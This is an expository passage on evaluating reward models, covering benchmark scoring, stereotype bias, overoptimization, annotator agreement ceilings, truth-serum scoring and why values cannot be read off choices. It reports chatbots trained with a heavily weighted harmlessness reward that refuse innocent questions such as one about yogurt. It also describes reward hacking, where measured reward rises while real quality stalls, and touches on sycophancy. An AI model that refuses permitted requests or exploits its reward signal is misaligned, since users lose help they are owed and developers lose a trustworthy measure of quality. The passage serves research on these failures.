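General-purpose models can also act as judges. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well they evaluate AI agents' work on computer tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%, just below the 90% that the paper calls a common working bar for a reward model used in training.

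Accuracy depends on the scoring rule. A reward model that ranks at random picks the best of four answers a quarter of the time, but puts all four in the right order only once in 24 attempts on average. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test on long research reports, counts a full ranking as correct only if every position is right. The treatment of ties can also change the results. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, one model gave no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranked seventh when ties counted as errors and second when they were left out.

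Scores are lower when the right answer depends on who is asking. Ma and colleagues built pairs in which one answer met a particular user's stated needs and the other deliberately ignored them. No model scored above 75.94% in any subject area. The models did not see the user's profile, so they could succeed only where personal needs overlapped with general ones. Even these scores may be slightly inflated, because human graders also found the rejected answers less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the preferred ones), which gave the models another clue.

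### Stereotypes in highly ranked models

An overall score can also hide failings that largely cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, on StereoSet, a collection of short texts with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. An earlier Skywork reward model, which scored 92.8% on RewardBench, gave the stereotype the higher reward in 51% of pairs, which looks neutral. By subject, the rate was 64% for gender, 58% for occupation, 43% for race and 40% for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

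RewardBench scores did predict some socially relevant behaviour. Across the 24 models with published scores, their rank correlation with average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics was 0.80. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender, which was not statistically significant. The results for race and religion mostly reflected which language model family each reward model was built on.

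The measured bias varies with the test and the instructions. One reward model showed almost no gender bias on a test that swaps pronouns, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. Another often gave irrelevant sentences higher rewards than relevant but stereotypical ones, but an explicit instruction to continue the text reversed this pattern. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models, so it is unclear how much of the bias would carry over to chatbots.

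The results also do not show that the reward models mispredict their raters. If raters tended to choose stereotypical answers, a reward model that learned to prefer them would predict the raters' choices more accurately.

### Ten reward models with a known answer

Developers use reward models for reinforcement learning and also for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest reward is used. To be useful, a reward model's accuracy score should predict how good the resulting chatbot's answers will be.

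*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested this directly. Nobody can look up the true human reward of an answer, so the researchers built an artificial case in which they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn to stand in for real human preferences and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations.

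For each combination, they measured how accurately the copy ranked pairs from RewardBench, then optimized a chatbot against the copy and compared it with one optimized against the true reward. If optimizing against the true reward raised that reward by 2 points and optimizing against the copy raised it by 1.2, the copy delivered 60% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy therefore helped predict the share, but copies with similar accuracy could lead to very different chatbots. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two improved the prediction only slightly.

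Calibration error was a poor predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This makes sense for best-of-n sampling, because only the order of the rewards affects which answer is selected. A badly overconfident reward model can therefore select the same answers as a calibrated one.

The artificial setting probably overstates accuracy, because random label flips are a mild kind of error and real raters also make systematic mistakes.

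### Accuracy on a system's own answers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of the gaps between rewards does matter in reinforcement learning. Its key quantity is *reward variance*, how much the rewards differ among the answers a chatbot is likely to give to a prompt. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so if all the likely answers have almost the same reward, their probabilities change only slowly.

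The researchers proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if the gaps between its scores are tiny.

Experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot supported this. An existing reward model served as the ground truth, and the researchers made a copy that ranked all answers in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores. This copy had 100% accuracy, yet it improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on ordinary dataset pairs. The negative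 correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including the altered copy, and the researchers warn that it does not hold in general.

A slow start is not in itself a failure of value fidelity. With best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small its gaps. A different result from the same experiments bears more directly on fidelity. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of existing dataset pairs and pairs of the chatbot's own answers, then measured accuracy on both kinds. Four of the five were:

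| Training pairs from the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on dataset pairs | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model that scored highest on dataset pairs was the least accurate at judging responses from the chatbot it had to train. According to Razin and colleagues, such reward models tend to cause *reward hacking*, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to represent stalls or falls.

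Wen and colleagues had tried a similar change to their test, drawing the test answers from the chatbot they were about to optimize, and found no consistent benefit. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, because Razin and colleagues deliberately varied how familiar the reward models were with the chatbot's answers. The reward models in the 2024 study were probably about equally unfamiliar with the chatbot's answers, since they were all trained on the same pairs and differed only in label noise.

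### How optimization finds the errors

Both studies took those test answers from the chatbot before it was optimized. Optimization then moves the chatbot towards answers that were rare or absent in the test. *Overoptimization* is the point at which raising the reward further no longer improves the true quality, or lowers it.

The simplest version needs nothing more than random error. Wen and colleagues consider a reward r that equals the true reward r* plus independent noise z:

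r = r* + z

If both are normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_r² for the true reward and σ² for the noise, an answer with reward r has an expected true reward of d × r, where d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²). The answers with the highest rewards are partly good and partly lucky. In this special case, accuracy fixes d exactly, because the study's integral for accuracy simplifies to:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

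At 90% preference accuracy, about 90% of each extra point of measured reward is real improvement. At 75% accuracy it is half, and at 60% only about a tenth. The true reward still goes up, but more slowly than the measured reward.

The experiments did not always follow this pattern. When one of the ten reward models was treated as the truth, the true reward hardly declined however far the optimization went. When another was, the true reward fell noticeably for almost every copy, including copies of similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so the errors must have been larger, or more one-sided, among the answers that optimization favoured.

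A made-up example shows how a test can miss errors like these. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a chatbot's answers contains an invented citation, and the reward model gives such answers its highest rewards. A test of 2,000 pairs contains 4,000 answers, so about four of them have invented citations. If the reward model gets all four pairs wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. But if the reward model is used to pick the best of 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one has an invented citation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and whenever one does, the reward model picks it. Reinforcement learning could even teach the chatbot to invent a citation every time.

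Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained chatbots to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, using a harmlessness reward model built from HH-RLHF comparisons. When the balance leaned heavily towards harmlessness, the chatbots refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high rewards, but a second harmlessness reward model, not used to train the chatbots, penalised them.

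The likely explanation is that the comparisons rarely included a refusal losing to a helpful reply to an innocent question. Tanwar and Atanasova's results support this. Their reward models trained only on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF were right 98.7% of the time when the chatbot should refuse, but only 5.8% of the time when it should answer. A test of only dangerous requests would have shown just the first figure. Lee and colleagues did not see the problem on the BeaverTails dataset because its prompts are harmful, so refusing was the correct response.

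All these reward models were small by current standards, and the yogurt mistake would be easy to fix today. But a larger reward model also learns from a limited set of pairs, and optimization can still lead a chatbot to write responses unlike any in that set.

### Collecting fresh pairs

Developers can respond well to this problem by collecting new comparisons from the optimized chatbot. In the citation example, optimization has made a rare error so common that 63% of answers contain it, and a sample of ten would almost certainly include it. Raters who recognise the invented citations will choose against them. The reward model's accuracy on the new pairs will drop sharply, and developers can use those pairs to retrain it.

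Razin and colleagues' table suggests that this kind of retraining need not reduce accuracy much elsewhere. Taking half of the training pairs from the chatbot's own answers raised accuracy on such answers by 5.3 points and lowered accuracy on dataset pairs by only 0.4. A second reward model, like the one that revealed the yogurt refusals, is a cheaper check than new raters, though it may share some of the first one's errors if it was trained on similar data.

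Fresh pairs make the test cover the answers that matter again, which is one of the conditions a working check has to meet. This only lasts for a while, because further optimization against the retrained reward model changes the chatbot's answers again. A good score on the current answers does not show how well the reward model will score the answers that later optimization produces, so developers have to repeat the test after each round. Weather forecasters have an easier task in this respect, since errors in their models do not change the weather.

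The new pairs also get harder to judge as the worst answers disappear, and raters may disagree about them more often. New comparisons still record only what raters choose. Suppose optimization has made the chatbot warmer and more fluent, but it still recommends ibuprofen to the patient with back pain. If 80 out of 100 new raters prefer that answer, a reward model that predicts an 80% chance of that choice will get the best possible score on the new pairs too.

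## Annotator agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

In the back-pain example, 80 out of 100 raters chose the answer that recommends ibuprofen. A reward model that has to name one answer can match at most 80 of those 100 choices, so the pair's *accuracy ceiling*, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on its labels, is 80%. Developers usually have only one rating per pair, plus a smaller set of pairs that two or three people labelled. They report how often those people agree and sometimes treat that figure as the ceiling. But two raters drawn at random from this group would choose the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is below the 80% ceiling.

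### Measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so their raw agreement was 99.5%. But someone who accepts everything would agree with the second annotator that often without looking at the pairs. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

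κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both people kept their usual proportions of each label but assigned the labels at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the 200 pairs, p_o and p_e are both 0.995, so kappa is 0.

When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, p_e is one half and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. For larger groups of raters, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Fleiss' kappa if everyone labels every item and Krippendorff's alpha if not. Weighted kappa counts nearby ratings as a smaller disagreement than ratings at opposite extremes.

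*Self-agreement* is the share of items on which a person gives the same answer when asked again. Few preference datasets include the repeated questions needed to measure it.

### Rates in preference data

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early and influential collection of comparisons, mostly between summaries of Reddit posts. The hired labelers agreed with one another 72% to 73% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*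 (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes 76% for the summaries and 73% for InstructGPT.

Newer figures are similar, although the answers being compared have improved greatly. In *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), travel experts comparing itineraries agreed 71.7% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts comparing long research reports, with a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on a sample of 300 pairs. Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging. In *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, they agreed 70% of the time about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness.

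Some datasets have much higher published figures, partly because their makers removed disagreements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, put the discarded labels back into HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, another dataset, they found 0.268.

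Removing outliers discards careless labels, but also labels from people who honestly see things differently. Tight definitions can have a similar effect. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified violence on television and pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that classification, even though the labelers agreed on it.

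### Two datasets with 75% agreement

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71.4% agreement "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. This is a common mistake. Agreement compares two people's labels, both of which may contain slips, but a model need not make slips of its own. Two invented datasets show how much this can matter.

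In the first, every pair has a better answer that all raters recognise, but they sometimes click the wrong button. Each rater independently reports the shared answer with probability r. Two raters agree if both report it or both slip:

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.75

The solution is r = 0.854. A predictor that always names the shared answer therefore matches 85% of labels.

In the second dataset, raters are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half. They agree 100% of the time on the first half and 50% of the time on the second, which again averages 75%. The best predictor gets every unanimous pair right and half of the rest, so the ceiling on accuracy is 75%. Real datasets contain both kinds of pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which annotators split 11 to 11 and another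 on which they were unanimous.

These datasets are the two extremes. Let d be the gap between the shares of raters choosing each answer, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Two raters agree on that pair with probability (1 + d²)/2, and the best predictor matches a rater with probability (1 + d)/2. For a given average of d², the average of d is highest when every pair has the same gap and lowest when every gap is 0 or 1. If overall agreement is A, the ceiling must therefore lie in this range:

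A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 71.4% of pairs, the ceiling on accuracy could be anywhere from 71.4% to 82.7%. Adding a third rater doesn't narrow the range, because three raters would be unanimous on 62.5% of pairs in both invented datasets. The datasets first differ with four raters, who would be unanimous on 53.1% of pairs in one and 56.3% in the other.

In the summary comparisons, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers judged summaries much as the labelers did, agreement would have risen to 78% in the first kind of dataset and stayed at 72% in the second. The ceiling for those comparisons was therefore probably about 83%, near the top of its range. Qu and colleagues made this kind of calculation for their travel experts, converting 71.7% agreement into a reliability of 83.9% by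 assuming random slips and three possible responses.

Reward models can learn the majority's answer even when many labels are mistaken. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. In 14 of the 16 cases, the model kept more than 88% of its best accuracy. Its probabilities moved towards 50%, but its rankings mostly stayed the same.

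This also explains how an automatic judge can seem to outperform people. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and two graders gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. An automatic judge matched the majority grade 67.9% of the time. Majority grades contain fewer slips than one person's grades, so they are easier to match.

When many people have labelled each item, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) does this from *soft labels*, the estimated probabilities of each label. The lowest possible error rate is the average probability of the less likely label. But this estimate is wrong if the soft labels are biased. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes a case where the estimated minimum was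 higher than the error an image classifier had achieved.

Using the same labels to estimate the ceiling and to test the model is also circular. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for each purpose. If a model then beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the paper's rule is to suspect a leak or a bad estimate rather than claim superhuman performance.

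### Asking the same people twice

Even with a thousand labels per pair, an even split could mean either that half the raters firmly prefer each answer or that nobody has a preference and everyone is guessing. In the first case, the raters have a lasting disagreement that a system faithful to their values would have to deal with, while in the second they have no preference for it to be faithful to.

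Repeat labels can separate them. The table covers three datasets, all with 75% agreement between raters:

| Source of the disagreement | Self-agreement | Ceiling, rater unknown | Ceiling, rater known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared answer and random slips | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Half unanimous, half split by firm preferences | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Half unanimous, half guesses | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The ceiling on accuracy depends on the information given to the predictor as well as on the labels. Adding each rater's history can raise the ceiling only if the raters differ in lasting ways.

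People often agree with their own earlier judgments less than one might expect. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them repeated comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The paper's reward model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 73.9% self-agreement rate, but self-agreement is not a ceiling either. By the formula above, a rate of 73.9% allows a ceiling of up to about 85%, and that rate is based on only 46 comparisons.

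Moral choices have been somewhat steadier. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in each of three to five sessions, with the details shuffled so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the considerations were finely balanced. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found rates of 10% to 18% for controversial cases.

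Participants with less stable choices were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that instability may come from people really changing their minds. Some participants came to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them. This could mean that they were tired or that they were forming a view, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

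Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Those ratings are hard to interpret as an expression of any value. Their other results suggest that not all inconsistency is harmless error. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging more labels would not remove an error that tends in one direction.

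They also point out that repeat labels can't detect differences in how raters interpret a word. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean comforting. Each rater's repeat labels will match perfectly, but the two raters will keep disagreeing with each other because they interpret the word differently, not necessarily because their values differ.

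Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, built self-agreement into the test. They estimated how consistent each annotator was, used that to separate the annotator's stable opinions from noise, and compared a model's predictions with those opinions. On a standard task of detecting toxic comments, the usual score was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The corrected score was 0.73 because it counted individual disagreements with the model that the usual test left out.

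Without repeat labels, researchers can still read the disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. More than 75% of the disagreements they examined involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. In one pair, two AIs answered whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53, and people differed over which answer they preferred. Factual errors and similar failures played a part in only 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like a difference in taste, though only repeat labels could show whether those tastes are stable.

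### The limit in ordinary prediction

Log loss has a similar limit. A forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the lowest possible average log loss, which is called the *entropy* of the data source. Entropy is 0.693 for a fair coin and 0.500 for the back-pain pair. Like the accuracy ceiling, it depends on what the forecaster can see, since knowing who the rater is may remove some of the uncertainty.

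The limits on accuracy and log loss can rank datasets differently. In the invented dataset with random slips, the best possible accuracy is 85% and the lowest possible log loss is 0.416. In the one with unanimous and evenly split pairs, the best possible accuracy is only 75%, but the lowest possible log loss is also lower, at 0.347, because a forecaster who knows which pairs are unanimous can be certain about half the data.

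A model that reaches either limit predicts the labels as well as anyone could with the same information, but the labels may still be wrong. If a weather station's thermometer reads two degrees high, a forecaster can learn to predict its readings as accurately as those of a good thermometer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the same warning about human labelers. It used one company's labelers to both train and evaluate its models, and noted that a good result showed a fit to those labelers, not that their judgments captured what mattered. A better thermometer would reveal the error in the station's readings, but nobody agrees on what would be a better measure of human values.

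### Predicting the split

A developer who thinks people differ for good reasons can ask a model to predict how opinions split, as well as which answer most people prefer. Reward models already produce probabilities, so in principle they could do this, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard ones don't do it well. The models they tested predicted about as strong a preference on pairs that divided people as on pairs that didn't, even after training on every individual label. The researchers' alternative gives each answer a range of rewards instead of a single number, with a wider range where opinions vary more. It was considerably better at identifying the divisive pairs.

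*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a group of reward models and aims for the share that score an answer higher to match the share of people who prefer it. For the back-pain pair, four out of five models should score the ibuprofen answer higher. Checking such predictions against new raters' choices with a proper scoring rule is a real held-out test of how opinion divides.

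The method needs several labels per pair from varied people, which most open datasets lack. For one of its four datasets, the paper had to use votes from other reward models instead of from people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an attempt to collect more varied data from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They were instructed to give their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value.

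Even a system that correctly predicts the split must still choose an answer, and under a simple majority the larger group always wins. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of voters explicit. A developer specifies which groups sit on an imaginary jury and in what proportions, and the model predicts how that jury would decide. Suppose that 80% of lay people but only 5% of pharmacists prefer the ibuprofen answer. A jury of lay people would choose it. On a jury with equal numbers of each, the ibuprofen answer's expected share of the vote falls to 42.5%, and the paracetamol answer wins. The model can predict both verdicts, but accurate prediction doesn't settle who should be on the jury.

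### Rewarding honest answers

These methods assume that people answer carefully and sincerely, but raters may click carelessly or choose what they think the company wants, and nobody has an answer key to check them against. Paying raters to agree with one another would give anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it.

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a solution called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains that the method rewards answers that are "surprisingly common". The *information score* for giving answer k is:

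ln(x_k / y_k)

x_k is the share of people who gave that answer, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. An answer that half of people give scores ln 2, or 0.69, if the mean prediction was a quarter, and −0.41 if it was three quarters.

A *prediction score* rewards accurate guesses about other people. If p_k is the share that a person predicted for answer k, her prediction score is the sum over all answers of:

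x_k ln(p_k / x_k)

This is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a perfect prediction scores zero. A person's total is her prediction score plus her information score times a positive constant.

Suppose the 80 raters who chose ibuprofen predicted that 95% of people would do the same. The other 20, who knew about the drug interaction and realised that many people didn't, predicted that 75% would choose ibuprofen. The geometric means of the predictions are then 0.906 for ibuprofen and 0.069 for paracetamol. Ibuprofen scores ln(0.8/0.906), or −0.12, and paracetamol scores ln(0.2/0.069), or 1.06. The minority's answer scores higher because it was more common than the raters predicted. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes a rule that treats such an answer as correct, even if only a minority gave it.

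Honesty pays because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that either 80% or 40% of people prefer answer A, and considers the two equally likely. Someone who prefers A will then think 80% more likely, and she predicts that 67% of people prefer A. Someone who prefers B predicts 50%. If everybody else is honest and the group is large, the expected information scores are:

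| Real preference | Expected score for answering A | Expected score for answering B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| B | −0.19 | 0.11 |

Both do best by telling the truth. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) restates the general proof, which uses the same inequality that makes the log score proper.

The method assumes that people start from the same prior, update it correctly, and expect the others to be honest. It also needs a large group, because it compares predictions with the observed shares. If everyone already knows those shares from a published poll, a person's own opinion adds no information and the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero. The advantage also shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. This is quite likely with chatbot answers, since one rater may choose the ibuprofen answer for its tone and another because she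 thinks the advice is sound. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy*, which uses the score to train language models not to flatter their users, has the same problem when different chains of reasoning reach the same answer.

*Peer prediction*, a closely related method, scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), peer prediction needs only one question, but whoever runs it must already know the common prior. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) drops some of the older methods' assumptions about what people believe after making an observation, and instead assumes limits on how people update their beliefs. Its researchers knew of no setting in which it was reasonable to assume that people end up with the same beliefs.

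The truth serum favoured the safer drug in the back-pain example because 20 raters knew about the interaction and the other 80 did not expect their answer. A mistaken minority would have scored just as well if it had also been larger than expected. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shows that the method rewards people for the information their answers carry about other people's answers, and its formula includes no information about the patient's kidneys.

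Suppose answer A in the last table recommends ibuprofen and nobody has discovered the interaction. The expected scores don't change. A rater who prefers ibuprofen expects 0.05 for choosing it and −0.28 for choosing paracetamol, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting her preference honestly, even though ibuprofen would harm the patient.

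## Why equal predictions can come from different values

Even if every rater answers honestly, someone who wants to serve the raters still has to infer their values from their choices. A person's choices depend on her values and also on things like her beliefs, habits and mistakes, and different combinations of these can produce identical choices. Two theories that assign her opposite values can therefore get the same held-out score, and collecting more of her choices won't help tell them apart.

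### Three explanations of one click

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. The *reward* R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The *planner* p is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all her biases and errors. Together they produce her *policy* π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

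p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that he knows the policy completely, and so can already predict everything the person will do. He only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Suppose a rater always clicks on the warmer of two answers. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for the warm answer | Reward for the curt answer | Click |
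|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Warm |
| Perverse: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Warm |
| Indifferent: clicks on warm answers whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Warm |

A chatbot that served the first rater's values would be warm and one that served the second's would be curt, while the third rater wouldn't care either way.

The perverse pair exists for any person. If −p is the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The same thing happens in the Bradley–Terry model once we include a number β for how strongly rewards influence choices:

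P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Reversing the signs of β and both rewards leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and therefore every held-out log-likelihood. In the back-pain example, a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of ibuprofen with β = 1 predicts that 80% of raters will choose it. A gap of 1.39 in favour of paracetamol with β = −1 makes the same prediction. Developers who treat the answer with the higher reward as better are assuming that β is positive.

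People with opposite aims can also act alike for sensible reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money, and call because she has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because she has concluded from his confidence that he holds the two cards. Her reward in the first case is exactly the negative of her reward in the second.

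Watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would normally show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they point out that an observer who infers her values this way already assumes a great deal about how people behave. They also consider looking inside Alice's head to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That could work if the observer knew what the parts of her reasoning represented, which is hard to establish for a brain.

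Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from behaviour. Both fields have to add assumptions, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when people choose rationally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the person's situation. If a driver gains five points on entering a town and loses five on leaving it, her total for driving through doesn't change, and neither does her best route. Observing rational people in enough different environments can resolve much of this ambiguity, but more environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational people are.

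A good fit doesn't confirm the assumed planner either. Researchers usually assume that people maximize a reward with some random variation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this assumption can account for any policy that gives every available action some chance. The method will therefore find a reward that fits even if people choose in some other way, in which case that reward may not be theirs. Comparisons of answers are slightly more informative, because raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A would contradict the Bradley–Terry model, but the model can still fit raters who consistently overlook the same mistake.

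### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The Scientist AI's preference for brief theories is a version of this rule. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

If a planner and a reward together produce the person's policy, a short program can apply the planner to the reward and output the policy. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the pair. Another short program can turn the policy into an indifferent planner, which follows the policy whatever the reward, and add a reward of zero. This indifferent pair is therefore about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. So is a planner that maximizes reward, paired with a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else.

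The perverse pair is also about as simple as the pair it reverses, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Still, if the minus signs take 20 bits and each bit halves the prior, the perverse pair starts with about a millionth of the sensible pair's weight. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic command is to minimize, it may be the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation take little code. They acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0, but the designer would already have to know the correct pair.

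Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner doesn't use the reward and so takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how large each human bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this bias for each good. The indifferent pair doesn't need these details, because under it nothing is a mistake.

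*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) presents this part as a conjecture, and referees for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, questioned it in their reviews. One wrote that the paper had not justified its assumption about complexity, and that the extra code might be long enough to make the result unimpressive. This referee accepted the assumption after reading the reply. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any people.

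The argument for complexity has a gap. Human biases are complicated, but they affect behaviour, so the policy is complicated too. If the shortest way to reproduce a person's behaviour is to simulate her actual goals and reasoning, the reasonable pair could be as simple as any other, but the perverse pair would still be almost as simple.

One might also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and some of the possible combinations are degenerate, such as an empty universe with a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen. But physicists can often run experiments to test what would happen under different conditions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the observer already knows the result of every such experiment, because the policy covers every situation,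 and still can't tell what the person values.

### Assumptions about how people go wrong
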